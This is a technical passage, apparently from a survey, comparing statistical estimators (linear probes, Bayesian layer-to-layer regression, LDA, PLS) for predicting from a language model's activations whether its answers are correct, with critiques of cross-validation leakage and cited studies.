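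They also compared the units L1 selected with those that had the largest weights under L2, and at most a quarter of the selected units were on both lists. This comparison is less informative than the resampling, because L2 spreads weight over whole groups and the largest single weight may not be in the most useful group. Still, the L1 list is clearly one of several that would predict about equally well.

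*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) makes the list of selected neurons more repeatable by fitting an elastic net to 20 random subsamples, each half the size of the training data, and keeping only the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. Two near-identical neurons may each be selected in only some subsamples, so that both fall below the threshold even though the information they share is useful every time. The L2 part of the elastic net reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An unstable list matters little to someone who only wants a score, because swapping one neuron for a close substitute hardly changes the prediction.

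### Choosing the penalty strength

One can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which starts by splitting the answers into equal parts (folds). For each candidate value, one fits the probe on all but one fold, scores it on the held-out fold, and repeats until every fold has been held out once. One then picks the value with the best average score. The training loss can't be used to choose $\lambda$ because it is always lowest with no penalty.

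That winning score is too good to report as the probe's performance, because each candidate's score contains some luck and picking the highest one favours lucky candidates. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) showed how large the effect can be by generating data with nothing to learn. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features, so the true error rate of any classifier was 50%. After tuning, the cross-validated error of a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) was below 30% on 38% of the datasets.

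Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the grade. Dakhmouche and colleagues used it for every probe and density score in their comparison, on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set:

1. They split the questions into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. They split the other four-fifths into four inner folds and used ordinary cross-validation there to compare nine settings, made up of three values of $C$ (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and three values of $\alpha$ (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).
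3. They refitted the probe with the best setting on the whole four-fifths and graded it on the fold set aside.
4. They repeated this for each outer fold and reported the average.

This takes 185 fits per estimator. Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error. Skipping the nesting would add much less bias here than in their simulations, because there are thousands of questions and only nine settings. But the best estimators in this comparison often differ by less than half a point of AUROC, so even a small bias could change their order.

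### How feature selection leaks labels

The same logic applies to every step that uses labels. Llama-3.1-8B has about 127,000 candidate features, one for each neuron in each layer update. Fitting elastic nets to all of them would be slow, so Dakhmouche and colleagues kept only the 100 that best separated correct from incorrect answers by F-value. They do not say whether they repeated this selection inside each fold or did it once on the whole test set.

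If the features were selected only once, using all the questions, the held-out labels influenced the selection. Suppose that all 127,000 features were independent noise and half of the answers were correct. The 100 best features would still have F-values above 11, because they would correlate by chance with the labels of these questions, including those in the held-out fold. A rough calculation gives a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.66 for a probe on those features, although its AUROC on new questions would be 0.5.

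The real bias is probably far smaller. With this many questions, a neuron with an AUROC of only 0.60 has an F-value of about 450, so if there are at least 100 such neurons, neurons that carry only noise won't be selected. The risk is greater with few labelled answers and weak signals, as in genetics, where researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes a remedy that takes little computation, which is to re-rank the features by F-value in each round, using only the samples not held out for testing.

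### A probe from 2026, step by step

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a direct probe for a slightly different label, whether a response contains claims that the documents supplied with the question don't support. The probe also uses the activations of a separate model, the observer, which reads the finished response and generates no text, so it can check responses from commercial models whose activations are inaccessible. The regression works just as it would on the answering model's own hidden states.

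They had 15,090 training responses with human annotations, and fitted the probe in four steps:

1. Run the observer over the documents, the question and the response, and average the hidden states of the response tokens at one middle layer. This gives a single vector $h$ per response.
2. Standardise each coordinate, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Without this, a coordinate with large values would need only a tiny weight to affect the prediction, and so would largely escape the penalty.
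3. Use PCA to reduce the standardised vector to 512 components.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty at $C = 1$.

All of these steps after the averaging are linear until the final S-shaped function, so they collapse into one. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, $W$ the matrix of PCA directions and $w$ the 512 fitted weights, the combined weights are

$$\tilde{w} = S^{-1} W w$$

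The score for a new response is one dot product, $\tilde{w}^\top h$, plus a constant. Computing it takes less than half a millisecond, compared with 60 to 198 milliseconds for the observer to process the text.

At the default penalty, the reduction to 512 components substantially improves the probe's AUROC on new responses. Without it, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training responses and 0.801 on new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. With the reduction, the AUROC on new responses was 0.894. Across all four observers, the reduction raised the AUROC range on new responses from 0.786–0.851 to 0.879–0.894.

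But a stronger penalty works just as well. When Rathmayr and colleagues kept every coordinate and chose $C$ using the training data, the probes scored 0.886–0.900, slightly better than with PCA. PCA and L2 can replace each other because they restrict the same directions. If the data hardly vary along a direction, a probe needs a large weight to use it. The squared penalty discourages large weights, while PCA removes the direction. Rathmayr and colleagues kept PCA because it needs no search for $C$.

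They disclose that they chose the width of 512 using test-set results, which is a leak of the kind described above. The leak can't have inflated the results by much, since using 256 components instead worsens them by at most 0.007. They chose the layer properly, by cross-validation on the training responses. The final layer was worse than the chosen middle layer by 0.054 to 0.078.

Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the response beat using a single token in all 28 combinations of layer and observer they tried. On MMLU, the answer token alone did better than an average, but that average included the question, which Rathmayr and colleagues left out of theirs.

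### SAPLMA, a forerunner with a neural network

The best-known probe of this type in 2023 was nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote or collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including the statement "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and fed them to two 32-layer language models. They then trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to predict whether a statement was true from the hidden state at one layer of the language model.

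Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not learn facts about the topic it was tested on. With OPT-6.7b, an early open model, its average accuracy was 71% using layer 20 and 64% using the last layer. Asking the same model whether the statement was true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave 54%. SAPLMA's accuracy rose to 83% with Llama 2 7B.

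This network has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same hidden state, and it had only about 5,000 statements to learn from. Another reason Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe is that a network with several layers can compute the answer from the activations itself, so its success doesn't show that the language model had already computed it.

A more serious problem with SAPLMA was its training data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained it only on affirmative statements, and that later researchers concluded it had learned a feature that correlated with truth in those statements but not in others. Linear probes can fail in the same way. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples without supporting documents, the probes scored only 0.642–0.723 at detecting unsupported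 claims, although other differences in the set-up contributed to the low scores. SAPLMA is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option as a statement, and chooses the layer on held-out data.

### Predicting the next layer

Layer-to-layer regression predicts layer updates instead of correctness. Dakhmouche and colleagues call their version the Bayesian Linear Lens. They took the idea from interpretability research suggesting that many layers do little when a model is hallucinating, which would make the next hidden state easy to predict with a linear formula. They don't report whether the updates were more predictable on incorrect answers, but the method only requires that correct and incorrect answers differ in some way in how one layer leads to the next.

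The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on the 99,842 training questions and divide its answers into correct and incorrect. For each group and layer, accumulate the sums of products that a regression needs, such as $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. Here $X$ has one row per answer, containing the previous layer's hidden state, and $y$ lists the updates of one neuron. The hidden states themselves can then go.
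2. For each neuron, fit one regression to the correct answers ($u = 1$) and another to the incorrect ones ($u = 0$):

$$y^{(l,i)} = w_{u,0} + w_u^\top h^{(l-1)} + \varepsilon_u, \qquad \varepsilon_u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

3. For a new answer, compute how surprising the actual update is under one regression, $-\log p(y^{(l,i)} \mid h^{(l-1)}, u)$, or take the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods.
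4. Keep the 100 most informative of these scores and combine them in an elastic-net logistic regression that predicts correctness.

Step 2 requires about 254,000 regressions for Llama-3.1-8B, but the 4,096 neurons in a layer share the same $X$, so they need only one decomposition of $X$ per group. Step 4 uses the same filter and nested cross-validation as the direct probe on raw neurons, so any difference in results comes from the features. An optional fifth step fits a second logistic regression to the score from step 4 and the maximum softmax probability.

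Consider a neuron whose update on a new answer is 0.4. Suppose the regression for correct answers predicts an update of 0.35 from the previous hidden state, the one for incorrect answers predicts 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The log ratio is

$$\frac{(0.4-0.05)^2 - (0.4-0.35)^2}{2 \times 0.3^2} = 0.67$$

so the update is about twice as probable under the correct-answer regression. On another question, the previous hidden state might lead to predictions of 0.6 and 0.3. The same update of 0.4 then has a log ratio of −0.17, which slightly favours "incorrect".

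This example also shows that layer-to-layer regression is a density estimator. Like the per-neuron model, it fits a Gaussian to each update, but the mean depends on the previous hidden state. If all the weights except the intercept are zero, the two models are identical. In practice, regression removes the part of the update that the previous layer explains and scores only the remainder. This helps if the explained part is irrelevant to correctness, but it discards useful information if that part is what separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

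The score also doesn't measure whether the previous hidden state was unusual. An unfamiliar question can produce a hidden state far from all the training data, but if the next update follows the usual linear pattern, the regression error will still be small. The Mahalanobis distance would be large for such a state.

Dakhmouche and colleagues justify conditioning on just one previous layer by arguing that each hidden state depends only on the one before. This is true of all the tokens' states taken together, but only approximately true of a single token's state, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The regression treats that information as noise.

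### Truncated regression

With 4,096 predictors, the regressions run into the same difficulty as the covariance matrix, since many directions have almost no variance and the weights along them are mostly noise. Dakhmouche and colleagues therefore reduce the predictors first, with a singular value decomposition:

$$X = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of hidden states, and the singular values $s_k$ in the diagonal matrix $S$ measure how far the data extend along each one. If the data are centred, these are the PCA directions, and $s_k^2/n$ is the variance along direction $k$. The truncated regression keeps the 16 directions with the largest singular values, so each neuron has 17 coefficients to fit, including the intercept, instead of 4,097.

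Because the directions are uncorrelated, the coefficient for each one has its own formula, where $u_k$ is column $k$ of $U$:

$$\hat\beta_k = \frac{u_k^\top y}{s_k}$$

Dividing by $s_k$ is harmless for the 16 largest values but would cause serious errors for the smallest. Dakhmouche and colleagues chose 16 for simplicity and used it for all four of their models, noting that tuning it might help. As with any use of PCA, the directions with the most variance may not be the best predictors of the next update.

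### Bayesian ridge regression

The main version of the Lens treats the weights as uncertain. Before seeing any data, it assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian around zero with variance $\tau^2$:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I), \qquad y \mid X, w \sim \mathcal{N}(Xw, \sigma^2 I)$$

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes what the weights may be after seeing the data. Its logarithm, up to a constant, is

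$$-\frac{\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also a Gaussian. The terms in $w^\top(\cdot)w$ give its precision (the inverse of its covariance), and the terms linear in $w$ then give its mean:

$$\Sigma_n^{-1} = \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma_n X^\top y$$

Dakhmouche and colleagues write the last term of the precision as $I/\sigma^2$, using the noise variance where the prior variance belongs. Taken literally, their formula gives a posterior mean of $(X^\top X + I)^{-1}X^\top y$ regardless of the prior. This is probably a misprint, since their code closely follows a standard implementation that tunes the prior.

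The posterior mean is the same as the ridge estimate with penalty strength $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. What the Bayesian version adds is a predictive distribution that allows for uncertainty about the weights. For a new hidden state $x_*$, it is

$$y_* \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(x_*^\top\mu_n,\; x_*^\top\Sigma_n x_* + \sigma^2\bigr)$$

The variance has two parts. The noise $\sigma^2$ stays the same no matter how many answers there are. The term $x_*^\top\Sigma_n x_*$ shrinks as more data make the estimate of the weights more precise, and it is larger when $x_*$ is far from the training data.

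Choosing $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ requires no cross-validation. The Lens picks the values that make the training updates most probable when averaged over all the weights that the prior allows, using an iterative method due to David MacKay. Each round computes the number of weights that the data effectively determine,

$$\gamma = \sum_k \frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and then sets $\tau^2 = \lVert\mu_n\rVert^2/\gamma$ and $\sigma^2 = \lVert y - X\mu_n\rVert^2/(n-\gamma)$. These rounds repeat until the values settle.

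### Why the prior hardly matters here

Ridge regression multiplies each coefficient of the truncated regression by a shrinkage factor:

$$\beta_k^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\,\hat\beta_k$$

Since $s_k^2$ is the number of answers times the variance along the direction, the factor approaches 1 as the data grow. Suppose the smaller group has 30,000 answers and, under the prior, the expected variance explained by some direction is only 1% of the noise variance. Then $s_k^2$ is 300 times $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, and the factor is 300/301, so the prior changes this coefficient by only about 0.3%.

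The extra variance in the predictions is also negligible. With 16 predictors, it averages about $16\sigma^2/30{,}000$ over the training answers, or 0.05% of the noise variance. Even for a hidden state ten standard deviations from the mean along one of the 16 directions, it adds about 0.3%. The term that could have made the score sensitive to unfamiliar hidden states therefore has almost no effect on it.

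The results match this arithmetic. On all four models that Dakhmouche and colleagues used, the AUROC of the single-class scores differed by at most 0.0002 between ridge and truncated regression. For the likelihood ratio, the largest difference was 0.0022, well within the variation between folds.

Dakhmouche and colleagues attribute the Lens's performance to its Bayesian approach, but these experiments can't support that, because truncation had already removed the directions where a prior would have made a difference. The prior would matter if the regressions used all 4,096 directions, because many would have so little variance that the shrinkage factor would be near zero, and the prior would act as a gradual form of truncation. It would also matter if there were only a few hundred labelled answers. Either case would test the Bayesian version better.

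The Lens also needs more computation and memory than a direct probe. Its scores contain squares of the activations, so they can't be computed as a single dot product, and it has to store the directions and coefficients for every layer with a selected neuron. For open-ended questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues dropped the layer-to-layer regressions to save computation and memory, and used a sparse direct probe instead.

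## When the two kinds of estimator give the same rule, and when they differ

### From two Gaussians to a logistic curve

A likelihood-ratio score comes from a model of the activations given the label, and a direct probe is a model of the label given the activations. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If $u=1$ means that the answer is correct, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of correct and incorrect answers, then

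$$\log\frac{P(u=1 \mid h)}{P(u=0 \mid h)} = \log\frac{p(h \mid u=1)}{p(h \mid u=0)} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

Suppose that the hidden states of each group follow a Gaussian, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The log ratio is then half the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

$$\tfrac12 (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0) - \tfrac12 (h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1)$$

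Both distances contain the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which cancels. With $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the difference between the means, the log odds become

$$w^\top h + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Converting the log odds to a probability gives $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)})$, the same formula as the direct probe. Statisticians call the density version linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It estimates the means and the covariance and computes $w$ from them, whereas logistic regression fits $w$ directly.

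In the earlier single-neuron example, the two groups had means of 0.2 and −0.1, and both had a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and, with equal group sizes, the offset is −0.06. An update of 0.4 therefore scores 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.42, the same as before.

With several neurons, the inverse covariance can change the weights a lot. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and correct answers average 0.3 higher than incorrect ones on the first neuron but the same on the second. The weights are then 1.58 and −1.42. The second neuron doesn't predict correctness by itself, but subtracting it cancels variation that the two neurons share. The AUROC is 0.69 with these weights and 0.58 with the first neuron alone. A diagonal model ignores the correlation and gives the second neuron no weight, so its AUROC stays at 0.58 however much data it is fitted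 to.

### Which scores reduce to a direct probe

If a neuron's variance is the same for correct and incorrect answers, its likelihood ratio becomes linear. A logistic regression that combines 100 such ratios is then a direct probe on the same 100 layer updates, except that the penalty applies to rescaled inputs. Any other difference between the two must come from neurons whose variance differs between correct and incorrect answers.

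For layer-to-layer regression, more has to match. Suppose the regressions for correct and incorrect answers have the same slopes and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, and their predictions, $m_1$ and $m_0$, differ only by a constant $c$. The log ratio is

$$\frac{(y-m_0)^2-(y-m_1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(y - \frac{m_0+m_1}{2}\right)$$

This is linear in the update and the previous hidden state, so a direct probe given both could learn it. If the slopes differ, the score also contains products of activations, which an ordinary linear probe can't represent.

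A single-class score never reduces to a direct probe under these models. It uses only one distance, so nothing cancels the squared term.

### Unequal covariances

If each group has its own covariance, the squared terms remain in the likelihood ratio too:

$$\tfrac12 h^\top(\Sigma_0^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1})h + (\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0)^\top h + \text{constant}$$

The density method with this rule is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which can use differences in spread that a linear rule cannot. Suppose a neuron's update averages zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on correct answers and 1 on incorrect ones. The log ratio is $0.69 - 1.5y^2$, which favours "correct" when the update is within 0.68 of zero. The log ratio has an AUROC of 0.70, while any linear score on this neuron has an AUROC of 0.5.

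A logistic regression could learn the same rule if its inputs included $y^2$. For a whole hidden state, it would need the square of each neuron's activation and the product of every pair. With 4,096 neurons, that is about 8.4 million extra inputs, so the quadratic term adds millions of parameters to either kind of estimator.

### Shrinkage is a ridge penalty

The match goes beyond the formula. In a comparison of classification methods, Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, point out that an ordinary least-squares regression on the labels gives the LDA weights, up to a constant factor. This remains true with regularisation. Let $S$ be the sample covariance within the two groups. The covariance of all the answers together is $S + \pi_1\pi_0\delta\delta^\top$, and a ridge regression on the labels with penalty strength $\kappa$ per training answer solves

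$$(S + \pi_1\pi_0\,\delta\delta^\top + \kappa I)\,w = \pi_1\pi_0\,\delta$$

Since $\delta^\top w$ is a single number, one can move that term to the right:

$$(S+\kappa I)\,w = \pi_1\pi_0\,(1-\delta^\top w)\,\delta$$

The factor in front of $\delta$ is positive, so $w$ is a positive multiple of $(S+\kappa I)^{-1}\delta$. This is the direction LDA gives with a covariance shrunk towards equal variances, as in Ledoit and Wolf's method. A shrunk density model and a ridge regression with the matching penalty therefore rank answers in the same order.

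As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the weights approach those of unshrunk LDA, if the covariance is invertible. As $\kappa$ grows, the weights approach the direction of $\delta$, the difference between the means, and the score approaches a projection onto that direction. The weights of logistic regression with an L2 penalty also approach this direction when the penalty is very strong. At intermediate penalties, they generally differ slightly from those of shrunk LDA, because logistic regression uses the logistic loss instead of the squared loss.

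### What the Gaussian assumption is worth

If both methods lead to the same rule, one may need fewer examples to find it. Efron (1975) compared LDA and logistic regression on two Gaussians with a shared covariance. With unlimited data, both reach the lowest possible error rate. With $n$ examples, each has an excess error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Efron measures efficiency as LDA's excess error divided by logistic regression's.

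He concluded that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective, and that the ratio depends heavily on how far apart the groups are. Lee and Wang reproduce his values for groups of equal size. They measure separation by the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, and the table here gives its square root, in standard deviations. The AUROC column is calculated from the separation.

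| Separation | Lowest possible error rate | Best possible AUROC | Efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| 1.5 | 22.7% | 0.86 | 0.968 |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0.899 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.96 | 0.786 |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.641 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.99 | 0.486 |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.343 |

An efficiency of 0.641 means that logistic regression needs about 1.56 times as many examples as LDA. LDA benefits from easy answers because every answer helps it estimate the means. Logistic regression learns mostly from answers near the boundary, since an answer with estimated probability $p$ counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an answer at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%. When the groups are far apart, few answers are near the boundary.

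Estimators of correctness usually have AUROCs between about 0.8 and 0.95. In the table, the efficiency of logistic regression relative to LDA in this range is between roughly 0.8 and 0.99, so the well-known figure of one half would only apply to a much easier problem. Unequal group sizes increase LDA's advantage somewhat. Lee and Wang give an efficiency of 0.80 at a separation of 2, with many variables and nine-tenths of the examples in one group.

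These figures assume that the number of examples is large compared with the number of variables. In Lee and Wang's simulations with five variables and 50 to 1,000 examples, the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts. For a probe with 4,096 neurons and a few thousand answers, however, the error in estimating the covariance can easily outweigh the gain from modelling the activations.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied what happens when the density model is wrong. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a density model that treats the inputs as independent within each class, as the diagonal model does. With enough data, logistic regression has the lower error, but naive Bayes can approach its own, higher limiting error with far fewer examples, so it can be more accurate when data is scarce.

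The number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while for logistic regression it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the two-neuron example, the diagonal model would soon reach its limit of 0.58, and logistic regression would overtake it and then approach 0.69. But Ng and Jordan's result concerns logistic regression without a strong penalty. A penalty reduces the number of examples logistic regression needs, so it can weaken the case for the simpler density model.

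Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied the same question for linear classifiers on the frozen features of large pre-trained models. The statistical efficiency of naive Bayes motivated their work, and they noted that hardly anyone had examined alternatives to logistic regression, the default.

### A test on pairs of true and false answers

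Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of the information about correctness is in the difference between the means. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and with two datasets of dialogue responses, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. Each model read true and false answers from the dataset instead of writing its own, and the researchers took the hidden state at the last token.

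They standardised the activations, used five-fold cross-validation and reported the best layer for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between the means | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
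| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

The projection is labelled "Fisher" in their tables, which is misleading, because Fisher's discriminant would multiply the mean difference by the inverse covariance.

If the difference between the group means is removed, the best linear probe gives every answer the same score, whatever the dataset. This is because the slope of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to that difference. Without the difference, the slope there is zero, and the loss has no other minimum. The collapse to 0.499, which Lee and colleagues read as proof that the mean difference is necessary, was therefore certain in advance for a linear probe.

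The two-neuron example has the same property. Removing the mean difference removes the first neuron, and the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the second neuron had helped raise it from 0.58 to 0.69. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the other directions contribute. After the removal, only a nonlinear classifier could have found anything.

Converting the AUROCs in the other rows to separations between the groups, as in Efron's table, gives about 1.4 standard deviations for the projection and about 2.4 for the L2 probe. So the claim in the title holds if it means that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means, but not if it means that the mean-difference direction is enough, because the best weights also depend on how the neurons vary together.

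Some evidence supports a shared covariance. On TruthfulQA, the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two groups had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but this is weak support because two groups can have the same eigenvalues in different directions. A small neural network was a better test because it could have fit a quadratic term if that helped. Its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the L2 probe's in all nine combinations.

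### Why shrinkage helps and whitening hurts

Whitening multiplies the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. This doesn't change the predictions of a logistic regression without a penalty, because its weights can adjust to undo the whitening. With a penalty, whitening is harmful. The penalty normally shrinks the weights most in directions with little variance, where the estimates are mostly noise, and whitening removes this extra shrinkage by giving every direction the same variance.

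In whitened data $S$ is the identity matrix, so the ridge formula gives weights proportional to $\delta$ for any penalty strength. Converted back to the original activations, these are the weights of unshrunk LDA. Logistic regression should behave similarly, so the score of 0.790 roughly measures how badly LDA works here without shrinkage.

TruthfulQA supplied 4,135 answers. About 3,300 of them were used for training in each fold, too few for the sample covariance of Llama's activations to be invertible. With shrinkage, LDA recovers 73% of the gap between the projection and the L2 probe.

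Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 may come from activations that are not Gaussian or from a kind of feature selection by the L2 penalty. Using a test based on skewness and kurtosis, they rejected normality for both groups in all nine combinations. With thousands of answers, such a test can reject normality over trivial deviations, but some of these were not trivial, with excess kurtosis as low as −1.1, close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution. LDA is guaranteed to be optimal only when the data are Gaussian, while logistic regression requires only that the log odds be linear.

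Part of the gap between shrinkage LDA and the L2 probe has a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues picked a penalty that worked well for detection, whereas Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets the shrinkage without tuning it for detection. In a separate test on instruction-tuned versions of the models, changing $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the best-layer probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. That gain of 0.022 is two-thirds the size of the gap. A fair comparison would also tune the shrinkage.

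The folds may also have favoured flexible probes. They balanced the labels but did not keep answers to the same question together. TruthfulQA often has several similarly worded correct answers to one question, so some could end up in the training set and others in the test set.

### How many neurons carry the signal

Lee and colleagues also ranked the neurons with an L1 probe and refitted an L2 probe on the best ones. These are averages over the nine combinations:

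| Neurons | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All (3,584 or 4,096) | 0.950 |
| Best 200 | 0.933 |
| Best 100 | 0.919 |
| Best 50 | 0.896 |
| Random 100 | 0.840 |

They report that 200 neurons recover 98.3% of the full AUROC. The figure is 96% when measured from the chance level of 0.5 instead of from zero. Only four neurons ranked in the top 20 in all five folds.

The changing set of selected neurons doesn't prove that the signal is spread over many neurons, because an L1 penalty also chooses unstably when only a few nearly identical neurons carry the signal. The random sample is stronger evidence, because a hundred neurons picked without looking at the labels did slightly better than the projection of the whole hidden state onto the mean difference. This suggests that many neurons carry some information, and that weighting them properly matters more than including all of them.

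### Reducing the dimension with labels

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that the covariance hardly matters. They tested 11 models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion), on paired correct and incorrect answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they kept all answers to the same question in one fold.

They first reduced the hidden states with partial least squares (PLS). Unlike PCA, PLS looks for the directions that have the greatest covariance with the label. The first is the mean difference, $\delta$. PLS then removes what this direction explains and looks for the next one. After $k$ steps, the directions together span the vectors

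$$\delta,\ \Sigma\delta,\ \Sigma^2\delta,\ \ldots,\ \Sigma^{k-1}\delta$$

PLS therefore only multiplies by the covariance, which avoids the unstable step of inverting it. In the two-neuron example, $\delta$ is (0.3, 0) and $\Sigma\delta$ is (0.3, 0.27), and two steps are enough to recover the full LDA rule.

Performance peaked at two to eight dimensions for every model. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, and for Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 0.951 with two to 0.939 with 32. Each extra direction adds estimation error as well as signal, and with only about 1,300 training answers the error can easily be larger. Adding dimensions could therefore reduce performance even if correctness were spread over many directions, contrary to what Cho and colleagues argue. The location of the peak probably depends as much on the number of labels as on the model.

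Once they had eight dimensions, Cho and colleagues compared several classifiers with a linear probe in the same space. They used nine of the models:

| Classifier | Difference in AUROC from the linear probe | Models within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the two class centroids | −0.003 to +0.020 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.004 to +0.014 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.029 to +0.002 | 8 |
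| Support vector machine with a kernel | −0.024 to −0.004 | 7 |
| Nearest convex hull | −0.051 to −0.022 | 0 |

The centroid method scores an answer by whether it is closer to the mean of the correct answers or the mean of the incorrect ones. Cho and colleagues state that all five classifiers perform within 0.02 of the probe, but their results support this only for the two simplest density methods. The nearest convex hull method measures an answer's distance to the region that each class's training answers enclose, so it depends on the outermost answers and is probably more sensitive to noise.

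Cho and colleagues' centroid score is the difference between an answer's plain distances to the two centroids. It isn't quite the linear rule either, because the quadratic terms cancel only when the distances are squared. If the centroids are at −1 and 1 on a line, answers at 2 and 5 are each 2 units closer to the second centroid, so they get the same score. A linear score would rank the answer at 5 higher. The two scores give the same boundary between the classes, but their AUROCs can differ slightly.

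In a closer comparison on Qwen2-7B, again with eight dimensions, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.910, centroids and LDA 0.913, and QDA 0.921. The quadratic term may add a little, but the standard deviation between folds was about 0.04. Splitting each class into clusters reduced the AUROC to 0.886 with two clusters and 0.897 with three, so one mean per class seems to be enough.

The probe in these comparisons was restricted to the same eight dimensions. In their main results, a linear probe at each model's best layer scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher on all nine models than the centroids did in these comparisons, though the set-ups may differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues' probe also scored higher with more dimensions, rising from 0.910 with two PLS dimensions to 0.941 with five and 0.952 with the full hidden state.

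### Why covariance seems to matter in only one study

Lee and colleagues gained 0.086 by adding a shrunk covariance to the mean difference, while Cho and colleagues gained nothing from using LDA instead of centroids. The results differ because the covariances had different numbers of dimensions.

In eight dimensions, a covariance matrix has 36 distinct entries, which a thousand answers can estimate well. PLS also already used the covariance to choose those dimensions, so LDA adds little. By contrast, Qwen2-7B's full hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 6.4 million distinct entries.

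In an appendix, Cho and colleagues also tried LDA in the full space. On Qwen2-7B it scored 0.840, compared with 0.913 in eight dimensions. Centroids in the full space, with every coordinate standardised, scored 0.842, so using an unreliable covariance estimate was no better than using none. Across the nine models, full-space LDA scored between 0.549 and 0.842, while a probe on five PLS dimensions scored between 0.766 and 0.949.

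Estimation error explains the weak results of LDA better than their explanation, which is that the two classes have different covariances. The differences seem to be small, since QDA, which models them, improved on LDA by only 0.008. Estimation error also accounts for the results of Lee and colleagues, who stayed in the full space and found that LDA works well once its covariance is shrunk.

Standardising also raised the score of centroids in GPT-2's full space from 0.469 to 0.719, because without it a few coordinates with large values dominated the distance.

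### Comparing them at different label budgets

Cho and colleagues also varied the number of labels on Qwen2-7B. They refitted both PLS and the classifier for each budget:

| Labelled answers | Centroids | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
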